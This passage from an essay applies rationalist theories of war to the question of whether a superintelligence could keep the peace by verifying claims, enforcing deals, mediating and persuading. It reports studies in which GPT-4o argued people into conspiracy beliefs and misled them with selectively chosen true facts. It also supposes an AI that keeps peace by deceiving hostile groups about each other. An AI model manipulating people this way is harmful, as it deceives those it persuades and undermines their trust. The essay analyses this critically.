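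The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops a superintelligence. That state would be about to gain an enormous advantage and could hardly prove to its rivals that it would never use it.

### Stakes that the parties can't divide

Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and only one prince could be king. Fearon accepts that rational sides could fight over an indivisible prize, but he thinks few prizes are indivisible, because the winner can compensate the loser, or the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

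Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose two groups dispute a holy site worth $100 to each. They have even chances in a war that would cost each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Tossing a coin for the site gives them the same chances without the costs, so it is worth $50 to each, and both should prefer it. But the group that loses the toss has nothing and could still start a war worth $30. Unless something binds the loser to accept the result, the toss only postpones the fight. Powell compares this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves nobody any money if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court.

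This argument assumes that both groups would agree to toss the coin. If they consider the site sacred, they may refuse because they find the toss insulting, which is a psychological obstacle rather than a problem of enforcement.

### Clashing demands and spite

Fearon assumes that rational agents will settle on a peaceful solution if one is available to them. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the researcher Jesse Clifton drops this assumption and asks how AIs that maximize expected utility (choose whatever action best serves their goals on average) could end up in conflicts that all of them would rather have avoided. He includes private information and commitment problems in his classification of causes, and adds coordination failures.

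There are usually many ways to divide the stakes peacefully, and the two sides may aim at different ones. Suppose A and B each commit to accepting no less than $60 of Fearon's $100 before learning what the other has done. Each demand may be a sensible gamble, since either side would have backed down if the other had committed first. But the demands add up to $120, so the two sides have committed themselves to fight.

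The ability to make binding promises solves commitment problems but makes this danger greater. Clifton suggests that agents could protect themselves with conditional commitments. For example, they might agree to try a second bargaining procedure if their demands clash, and a third if the second fails.

He also considers agents for whom conflict isn't wasteful, because they want each other to lose. Spite shrinks the bargaining range. Suppose each person in Fearon's example dislikes every dollar the other receives as much as losing 50 cents. Both then prefer a split to fighting only if it gives each of them at least $44. If each dislikes the other's dollar as much as losing a dollar, there is no split that both prefer to fighting.

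Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely, but milder spite makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous because it narrows the range of agreements both sides prefer to conflict, and a narrower range is easier to miss. Better reasoning would not remove spite, since agents are rational in this sense if they pursue their goals effectively, and those goals may include harming someone.

### A laboratory test

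History provides poor tests of these theories, partly because researchers can't observe everything that leaders kept secret. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Kai Quek, 2015) therefore studied private information and commitment problems in a laboratory. According to the paper's supplement, participants played national leaders and bargained in pairs over a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents.

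The game had two stages. In the first, A proposed a split, and B either accepted it or went to war. The two countries were equally strong at this point, so war gave each 5 points minus 2 for fighting. If B accepted, A became stronger, and a war in the second stage would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each. In some rounds the computer held A to its original proposal, while in others A could change its demand in the second stage.

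The theory predicts that B will fight at once if A is free to change its demand. B could get only 1 point from a war in the second stage, so A would then demand 9 and leave B with 1. B gets 3 by fighting in the first stage. If the computer enforces A's proposal, A should ask for 7 and B should accept the remaining 3.

Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of war, while hiding players' costs of war from each other made no significant difference when power was about to shift. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), a longer study, found that all three forms of enforcement it tested reduced conflict. The evidence on whether costly signals reduced conflict was mixed.

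The finding about private information is less informative than it appears, because the experiment gave secrecy little chance to cause a war. When A could change its demand, the theory predicted war whether or not the costs were secret, so secrecy could not make war more likely. When the computer enforced A's proposal, secrecy could have mattered in principle. But the instructions gave every player a cost of 2, and players in the secret condition knew only that their opponent's cost was a whole number from 0 to 4. A therefore does best on average by demanding 6 or 7, and a B whose cost is 2 has no reason to fight over either demand.

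It is also uncertain how well a game played for small sums of money represents decisions about war. Quek suggests that the experiment may understate the importance of commitment problems, since people are probably less trusting when a broken promise could lead to deaths.

### What a superintelligence could verify

Teaching people to reason well would not remove these causes of conflict, since all of them can operate among rational agents. A superintelligence could do more by acting as a third party to human disputes. It might verify what each side claims about itself, enforce the deals they make, or propose a settlement.

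Verification addresses the problem of private information. Sometimes the possibility of proof is enough to bring everything into the open, a process that economists call unravelling. The strongest parties prove their strength to get better terms. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker, so the next strongest have a reason to come forward too, and this continues until silence reveals weakness. In the hypothetical dispute between A and B, A could start the process by offering slightly better terms to any B that proved it was tough. A weak B could then no longer hide its weakness by staying silent.

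Unravelling fails if the proof would also reveal something a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could admit foreign inspectors to show that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the rival could then attack it there, so a strong country will refuse the inspection. If the rival thinks the country is probably weak, it will make a demand that a strong country rejects, and war will follow.

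DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which each side binds itself to reveal its secrets only if the other side has bound itself to reveal its own and to act on an agreed settlement. A side that departs from this arrangement learns nothing, and the others act to limit its gains as much as possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under this punishment. (An outcome is efficient if no alternative would benefit one side without hurting another.) Once the commitments are in place, no side gains by abandoning its own while the others keep theirs.

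Each side will cooperate only if the other does, so they might wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by adapting a computer program that usually does whatever its counterpart would do in response to it, but has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. Each program simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one simulation happens to cooperate unconditionally, which ends the chain. To protect the secrets, AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to reveal, and the box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

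People can't copy themselves into a box, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for their scheme. A superintelligence that both sides trusted could replace the box. The threatened country would show it everything, and the AI would tell the rival that the country's army was strong without revealing the weak point. The AI would have more trouble checking whether the country was willing to fight. Clifton notes that even among AIs, the only way to check this may be to run simulations of what they would do, which take a lot of computing power, and people often don't know in advance how much they would endure.

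Verification leaves commitment problems untouched. The gunslingers already know everything relevant about each other.

### What it could enforce

If a superintelligence could stop any attack and hold everyone to their agreements, a weaker group would have less reason to fear a rival's growing strength, and the loser of a lottery would have to accept the result. It could also make leaders suffer the consequences of the conflicts they start. Quek's experiments directly support the case for enforcing agreements, since having a computer prevent A from breaking its word reduced conflict. All of this depends on whether people can rely on the AI to keep its own promises.

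The gunslingers' case also complicates the earlier distinction between stability by force and stability by acceptance, because an order can collapse without its enforcer even though everyone in it prefers peace. Both gunslingers may want a sheriff and be glad to obey, but they might still shoot each other if all enforcement stopped for a year. That would suggest they had merely submitted to the sheriff, even if they had wanted one all along.

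Enforcement can prevent a war caused by private information without revealing that information. In the hypothetical dispute, A gets 30 on average from a war, and B gets 40 at most. If the AI forbade war and imposed an equal split, both sides would do better than by fighting, and the AI would not need to know whether B was tough or weak. But A might look for another way to pressure B. Fearon compares bargaining before a war to bargaining before a trial, where private knowledge about the strength of a case can lead to an expensive lawsuit. A could gamble in a similar way on a strike or boycott. The AI could forbid these as well, but each ban would further restrict people's freedom.

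In Fearon's model, the ability to fight also protects the weaker side. A tough B can refuse any offer below 40 because it can go to war instead. If an AI removes that option, it can impose a split that gives B nothing, so B's share then depends on what the AI considers fair.

### What it could propose

If two sides are likely to make incompatible demands, the AI could suggest one settlement to both. A proposal that both sides know the other has heard stands out from the many other possible deals, and each side has some reason to expect the other to accept it. The AI doesn't need to use force or inspect anyone's secrets to do this. It works best before the parties have committed themselves, and it does little to stop someone who expects to gain by bluffing or by breaking the deal later.

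The AI would still have to choose a settlement. If it followed the argument that rational agents would divide the stakes according to their chances of victory, it would give the most to whoever was best at fighting. Suppose that A would have a 90% chance of winning a war over $100, and that the war would cost each side $20. A would gain $70 on average by fighting, so it would insist on at least that much. B would lose $10 on average, so it would rather get nothing than fight. If A got at least $70, neither side could do better by attacking, but B might reasonably question whether military strength should determine its share. If the AI used a different standard, such as need or equality, it would have to take sides in a dispute about which standard is right.

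| Cause of conflict | Verifying claims | Enforcing deals | Proposing a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Removes it where the AI can check the facts | Prevents violence, but lawsuits and strikes may replace it | Helps little |
| Commitment problems | Helps little | Removes them while the AI stays strong and trustworthy | Helps little |
| Indivisible stakes | Helps little | Makes a lottery or a payment binding | Can suggest a lottery or a payment |
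| Incompatible commitments | Shows each side what the other has already promised | Can cancel promises that clash | Can prevent them if it comes early enough |
| Spite | Leaves it in place | Restrains spiteful people without changing them | Leaves it in place |

These services might do harm if the AI could only partly provide them. Clifton warns that slightly improving people's ability to make binding commitments could increase the total damage from conflict, because people may make more threats when their threats are more believable. A modest improvement in disclosure could also backfire. A society that introduced AI mediation gradually might therefore become less peaceful before it became more so.

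Even with a complete set of services, spiteful people would still want to hurt one another. Only force would keep the peace among them, and a society with many such people would need an enforcer that never failed.

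## How much conflict comes from irrationality, and could an AI reduce it?

Fearon's models describe conflicts between people who make no mistakes in reasoning, but some real conflicts might never start if people reasoned better. How much an AI could help depends on how many conflicts begin with such mistakes and whether people would accept its corrections.

"Irrational" can mean at least three things here. People may hold false beliefs, for example that an enemy army is weaker than it is. They may reason badly, perhaps by noticing only the evidence that suits them. Or they may refuse to trade something they hold dear, such as a holy city, for any amount of money, though this may not involve a mistake. Better information can correct a false belief, but it may not help someone who reasons badly about what he learns.

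### Biases that favour hawks

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had found over forty years and asked how each would affect a leader in a crisis. To their surprise, every bias on the list favoured hawks, who are more willing to use force and more sceptical about the value of concessions.

Most people overrate their abilities and their control over events. They blame an opponent's hostile acts on his character and their own on circumstances, so they may mistake a defensive move for an aggressive one. They also think less of a proposal if it comes from the other side. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when researchers told them Palestinians had written it. People also take bad gambles to avoid a certain loss. Offered a choice between losing $890 for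 certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most choose the gamble, although it costs $900 on average. A leader who is losing a war may fight on for the same reason.

Kahneman and Renshon accept that hawks are sometimes right, as the British hawks of the 1930s were about Hitler. Most of their evidence comes from individuals in laboratories rather than from governments. These biases are present in nearly every dispute, but few disputes lead to war, so the biases alone can't explain why a particular war began.

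Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues studied a situation closer to a real crisis in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). About 200 players predicted how well they would do compared with the others, then played the leaders of fictional countries. Their predictions were too high on average, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. This doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the attacks, because aggressive people may also be more confident.

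In Fearon's dispute over $100, overconfidence leaves no deal that both sides prefer to fighting once their estimated chances of winning add up to 140%. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance, an adviser who lowers both estimates to 65% makes a deal possible. If each starts at 90%, the same 10-point correction leaves the total at 160%, and they still fight. A moderately persuasive AI might therefore prevent wars between slightly overconfident rivals but not between the most overconfident ones.

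### Self-serving ideas of fairness

Negotiations can also fail because each side sincerely believes that a fair settlement is one that favours it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed experiments that they and their colleagues based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Students read the same documents, played one side or the other, and had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they failed, the judge's decision applied and both lost money in legal costs.

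The students also predicted what the judge would award, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist nevertheless predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the driver. In a later version, 28% of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. People who already know which side they are on seem to interpret the evidence in that side's favour.

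This experiment is better evidence than the war games, because the researchers decided when each participant learned their role. It suggests that bias caused almost four-fifths of the failures among pairs who knew their roles from the start. The share is high partly because the experiment gave both sides the same documents and had a judge ready to impose a result, which left little room for private information or commitment problems.

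Warning the students about the bias made no difference, but in another experiment, asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI mediator could ask for this list in every dispute, and it wouldn't need to be superintelligent.

### Which causes of war are failures of reason

In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Chris Blattman starts from the same bargaining model as Fearon and sorts the reasons bargaining fails into five groups.

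| Blattman's cause | How it leads to war | Is it a failure of reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked interests | Leaders gain from a war while others bear its costs | No, if the leaders judge their own interests correctly |
| Intangible incentives | People value something that fighting brings, such as vengeance or glory | Not necessarily |
| Uncertainty | Each side must guess the other's strength and may be bluffing | No |
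| Commitment problems | Neither side can trust the other to keep a deal | No |
| Misperceptions | Leaders are overconfident or misread their enemies | Yes |

Of the five causes, only misperceptions are clearly failures of reason. The causes combine, so this doesn't mean that misperceptions cause a fifth of wars. For example, a small misjudgement can start a war if a commitment problem has already narrowed the range of acceptable deals. Better reasoning would prevent the wars in which a mistake made the difference, but nobody has established how many there are.

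Correcting mistakes, like revealing secrets, could also start a few wars, because a government may stay at peace only because it overestimates what it would lose by fighting. If Kahneman and Renshon are right that most biases favour hawkish views, such cases should be the minority.

### Refusing to trade

Blattman's intangible incentives include what psychologists call sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for material goods. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied them in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required people to compromise on an issue that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a material benefit, and others added a symbolic concession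 by the opponents on something the opponents themselves held sacred.

Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the opponents' symbolic concession reduced violent opposition. The deals were hypothetical, and people might react differently to a real one that was about to end a war. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a mediator can settle every dispute with compensation. Paying a group that loses a holy site might make it more likely to fight, even though such payments looked like a good way to settle disputes over stakes that can't be divided.

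These refusals may not be irrational. Economists usually call preferences rational if they are consistent, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A woman who would rather keep a holy city than have any amount of money can meet this standard. Her preferences conflict with the common assumption that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another, but that assumption is about what people want rather than whether they are rational.

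The hardening effect is more puzzling, because adding money to a deal seems to take nothing away from it. But the money can change what accepting means. Giving up land for peace may be a painful sacrifice, but adding cash makes it look like a sale. Similarly, a friend who would gladly help you move house for nothing may take offence if you offer her $20.

Such refusals can also be useful, because an opponent who knows that a group will never sell has less reason to bribe or pressure it. But if nothing could outweigh the city, its defenders should give up their health, schools and savings for the slightest improvement in its security. Almost nobody accepts this, so many sacred values probably have limits that people dislike discussing. Exchanging symbolic concessions may work because it lets people compromise without naming a price.

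An AI can correct people's false beliefs and faulty reasoning by their own standards, because hardly anyone wants to be wrong. Arguing people out of a sacred value would change what they want, which is harder to justify than correcting a mistake.

### An AI mediator

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how free discussion can lead to agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved more than 5,700 adults in the United Kingdom.

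Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a private opinion. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes to select the leading statements. Members ranked these and criticized the winner, and the system revised it using their criticisms.

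For comparison, one randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had some training and could earn a bonus. The experiment didn't include professional mediators.

The effect on division matters more for peace. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on a question as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose after mediated discussion but not when people only exchanged opinions. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority, but support for the majority's position still grew.

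The follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The rule for counting the predicted votes is therefore also a rule about fairness. An earlier version of the system could weight everyone equally or consider only the most dissatisfied person. The current version at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave the minority extra weight after the round of criticism.

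Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. A group can also agree on a statement because it is vague. For example, two communities that both endorse "a fair division of the water" may still fight over how much each can take.

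### Talking people out of false beliefs

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The result challenged psychologists' long-held doubt that evidence could do much to change such beliefs.

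*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the effect in two new experiments with 2,193 people. Belief fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, people who talked to an AI about an unrelated subject changed by only 1.4 points. Participants started at about 80, so the average believer still thought the theory more likely true than false. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

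Costello and colleagues also changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why it worked. The AI was still effective when it announced that it would try to change people's minds, when it halved the length of its replies, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. But when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The first experiment could detect only large differences, so some of the other features may matter a little.

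Deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain the results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed even though people know they are machines. Apparently, many people with strange beliefs respond to evidence but rarely meet anyone who knows enough to answer them.

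AI can also persuade people about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI still did better after the debaters were coached, but that lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide in a short time.

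### From an experiment to a peaceful society

None of these experiments measured violence. To conclude that AI could bring peace by changing minds, we would have to assume that it can persuade the people who would otherwise fight, that the changes last, and that persuasion still works when someone is trying to stop it.

The evidence on lasting change is mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted better, though the researchers followed participants for only two months. Perhaps a person who learns why a specific claim is false remembers the reason, while a general attitude drifts back under the influence of friends and news. An AI that talked to people every week might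 sustain its effect, but nobody has tested this.

The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and most had little at stake. Tessler and colleagues also chose their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, which would exclude many of the subjects people fight over. Strangers discussing the voting age are a poor model for peace talks between people who have lost relatives to each other's armies.

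Violence also doesn't require many people. Suppose 20,000 people are ready to fight because of a conspiracy theory. If an AI persuaded 23% of them to drop it, as in the more successful of the two new experiments, 15,400 would remain. That could still be enough for an insurgency, and the most committed would be the least likely to agree to talk to the AI. Changing the minds of ordinary citizens could still help, because governments find it harder to start wars that voters oppose, and insurgents depend on sympathizers for money and shelter.

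In a real conflict, someone would also try to discredit the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a mild version of this with 2,144 Americans who held mistaken beliefs about economics. One such belief, that when immigrants gain jobs everyone else must lose them, could easily set groups against each other. Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that it was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who read it argued more with ChatGPT rather than withdrawing from the conversation.

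Most of the effect survived the warning, which is encouraging for AI mediation. But the warning was a short message from researchers. A government preparing for war could spend years telling its citizens that the AI worked for the enemy, and could forbid them to use it.

An AI might also be biased. Clifton warns that a system that learns what people want by observing them may fail to correct for the biases behind their quarrels. An adviser trained on the decisions of overconfident generals could repeat their mistakes, and leaders would be less likely to question its advice if they believed it was free of human error.

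### Informing and manipulating

An AI that can persuade people to give up false beliefs can also persuade them to adopt new ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

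| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about equally good at misleading people and correcting them. In the first of these experiments, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger. The instruction hardly affected the AI's ability to correct people but removed most of its ability to mislead them, partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. After a second conversation exposed the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

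However, true claims can mislead people. Even when the AI had to be accurate, it raised belief in theories that were nearly all false by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A mediator could likewise mislead each side by telling it only about the other's generous acts.

One way to tell whether an AI is informing or manipulating a person is to ask whether she would feel misled about the subject if she later learned everything the AI knew and had left out. Another is to have the AI argue for the opposite conclusion under the same rules. If it shifts people's views just as far, its success doesn't depend on being right. By this standard, the AI in the first two rows of the table was manipulating people even when its conclusion was correct, while the AI in the third row came closer to informing them.

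An AI should also be open about its purpose and methods, because persuasion that stops working once people know them probably depended on deception. The conversations about conspiracy theories do fairly well on this test, since they still reduced belief by 9.1 points when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds. People should also be able to take their time, consult other sources and argue back. An AI that produces claims faster than people can check them makes this difficult, even if it means well.

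Listeners are poor judges of whether a persuader is misleading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied. Someone else would have to check what the AI says and omits, and a superintelligence might be able to mislead the checkers too.

Some disputes are about values and have no correct answer that an AI could teach. It can still explain what people would give up under each option and why others disagree. An AI whose task was to keep the peace would often have a reason to do more than inform people. For example, it might prevent a war by persuading two hostile groups that the other was friendlier than it really was. But this would be manipulation, and the peace would be in danger as soon as either group discovered the truth.

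## What would people still fight over if nothing were scarce?

A superintelligence might keep the peace by making everyone rich instead of changing their minds. If machines could build houses and grow food at almost no cost, people would have less reason to fight over land, oil or wages. But they could still fight over rank, because only one person can be first, and a few people may want to disrupt a comfortable society no matter what it gives them.

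### The argument from abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth could reconcile rivals who now see each other's gains as their own losses. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopian" futures come close to this standard, since almost everyone would be better off than today and almost no one worse off.

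He compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000. Suppose A and B each own 50 units of wealth and must decide how to divide the larger total that AI will soon produce. They can split it equally, or A can try to take 90%.

| Total after growth | Each side's share if equal | A's share after a grab | B's share after a grab | Chance of success A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75 | 135 | 15 | 41% |
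| 100,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 92% |

After thousandfold growth, B would be less desperate to resist a grab, because a successful one would still leave B 200 times richer than at the start, whereas after 50% growth it would leave B much poorer.

A also has more to lose when growth is larger, as the last column shows. Drexler assumes, as a rough guide, that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. Suppose a failed grab starts a fight that destroys all the growth and leaves each side with its original 50. With growth of 50%, an equal split gives A 0.58 of a doubling and a successful grab gives it 1.43, so A gains on average from trying if its chance of success is above 0.58/1.43, or 41%. With thousandfold growth, an equal split gives A 9.97 doublings and a successful grab gives it 10.81, so its chance of success must be above 92%.

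In this calculation, the extra reward for grabbing is 0.85 of a doubling in both cases, because 90% of any total is 1.8 times half of it. Only the amount that A risks has grown. Drexler thinks the reward would also shrink, in a way that the doubling rule misses. He says most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million.

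His argument requires A and B to decide before the growth happens, while they still compare every outcome with their present wealth. Their grandchildren may grow up with 50,000 each and think of it as normal. If the total has stopped growing by then, and a failed grab would cost A's side half its wealth, a 54% chance of success would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Abundance might therefore persuade people to found a utopia without giving their descendants the same reason to keep it. But the descendants may be less greedy than the doubling rule implies, because Drexler expects people to satisfy some desires completely and to share information goods that any number of people can use at once.

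Scarcity could also return through population growth. The economist Robin Hanson notes on his blog Overcoming Bias that people in other cultures have wanted descendants as numerous as the stars. A thousandfold increase in wealth is about ten doublings, so if the population doubled every 30 years, wealth per person would be back where it started after about 300 years.

### What growth cannot supply

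The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it succinctly. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, in *What is a positional good?* (2025), reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply can barely increase, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

Hirsch gave several reasons why the supply of some goods might be fixed. Nobody can make more paintings by dead masters. Crowds spoil other goods, such as a tourist destination that people enjoy because few others have found it. Status symbols lose their value when everyone has one, because people want them for their scarcity.

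A superintelligence could get around some of these limits. It might make copies of a Rembrandt that no expert could tell from the original, or build enough new places to relieve crowding. But it could not make a status symbol that everyone owned. Many later writers use "positional good" more narrowly than Hirsch did, to mean goods whose worth depends on having more than others, and rank is the purest example.

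The total amount of rank in a group can't change. If five people compete, their places add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the average place is third. When the person in fourth place climbs to second, she gains two places, and the two people she passes lose one each. If all five tie, everyone gets third place, so the total is still 15. In a group of *n* people, the average place is always (*n* + 1)/2, however rich or talented they become. Tyssedal points out that competition for positional goods is only roughly zero-sum, since the supply of some can grow a little, but competition for places in a ranking is exactly zero-sum.

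Such competition also wastes effort. In Hirsch's example, as more people seek leadership jobs, employers demand longer educations, and everyone studies for more years to compete for the same number of jobs. Greater wealth could increase the waste. If first place goes to whoever spends the most, people who are all a thousand times richer can each spend a thousand times more and still finish in the same order.

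### Giving up income for rank

To measure how much people care about relative position, Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, 48% preferred the first world, where they would earn half as much but more than everyone else.

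Rank mattered less for other things. Asked about weeks of holiday, 85% chose the longer holiday even though others would get even more. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a similar result from a random sample of Swedes, who on average cared a great deal about relative position in income and cars but not in leisure or car safety.

The participants gave up no real income by making these choices, and some may have had a practical reason for preferring the lower income. Someone who earns twice as much as everyone else can outbid them for the best house, even if shop prices are the same. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how a survey frames its questions, and that in real life people choose higher real incomes over higher relative ones. Many people move to richer countries where they will earn more but rank lower, which supports this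 view.

The surveys also describe people for whom an extra $50,000 would make a large difference. In a society with more wealth than anyone could use, people might not notice losing half their income. They might then choose rank over income more often than they do now, simply because they would be giving up less that mattered to them.

### Paying to make others poorer

People can also rise in a ranking by pulling others down. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) tested whether people would pay to do this. In 1998, 116 people in Warwick, mostly students, sat in anonymous groups of four and first earned money by betting. Two players in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, also received larger stakes and a gift. These two ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6.

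Each player could then destroy the others' money by giving up some of their own. Destroying £1 cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money by doing it, but 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. The price did not clearly affect how many players destroyed money, and the average amount destroyed fell only at the highest price, from about £5.60 per player to £3.15.

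Poorer players targeted money that others had received as a gift more than money won by betting. Richer players seem to have expected this and struck first. One player, who had received a gift and won the most money, wrote afterwards, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players", which was why he or she had "fried them first".

Zizzo and Oswald acknowledge that these expectations make the results harder to interpret, because envy, a sense of unfairness and fear of attack all led to the same behaviour. Players in the last stage could also only destroy money or do nothing, and some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to destroy it, although the instructions were neutral.

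Later researchers removed the unfairness with the "Joy-of-Destruction" game, in which two anonymous players start with equal amounts of money and choose whether to destroy the other's. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review dozens of such experiments. In the original version of the game, players destroyed money 8.5% of the time when the victim would know the other player had done it, but nearly 40% when the victim might blame chance.

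Fear explains much of the rest. In a related game, players could wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. Nobody used this power when only one of the two had it, but the rate of destruction was 77.8% when both did. In a similar study, about half the players struck first when both could, compared with 4% when only one could. Most of those who had struck chose to defend themselves instead once the researchers gave them a way to do so. In other experiments, 11% or 15.5% of people destroyed a stranger's money even without any threat.

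A superintelligence could change most of these conditions by protecting people from attack, dividing wealth by a fair procedure and making harm hard to hide. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) analysed 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of cases, but less often when the procedure was fair or others were watching. The minority who harm strangers without fear or grievance would remain, and their spite would narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. But destroying a stranger's few dollars is very different from violence, so the experiments can't show how many such people would be dangerous.

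Fairness may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because nobody earns a larger house or a better view when AI does all the work. Every remaining advantage would resemble the gifts that players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment received because of their surnames.

### Rebelling because the order is perfect

All these motives concern other people's wealth or intentions. The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a bitter former civil servant in St Petersburg, describes a motive that would survive even if everyone were equal and safe. He is answering Nikolai Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863), in which people live happily together in a great crystal building once they understand their true interests.

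The underground man imagines that scientists have worked out those interests and listed every human action in tables. He predicts that some gentleman will then propose destroying the whole arrangement, just so that people can live by their own foolish will again, and will find followers. He says that a man given every comfort will still do something harmful and absurd to prove that he is a human being and not a piano key.

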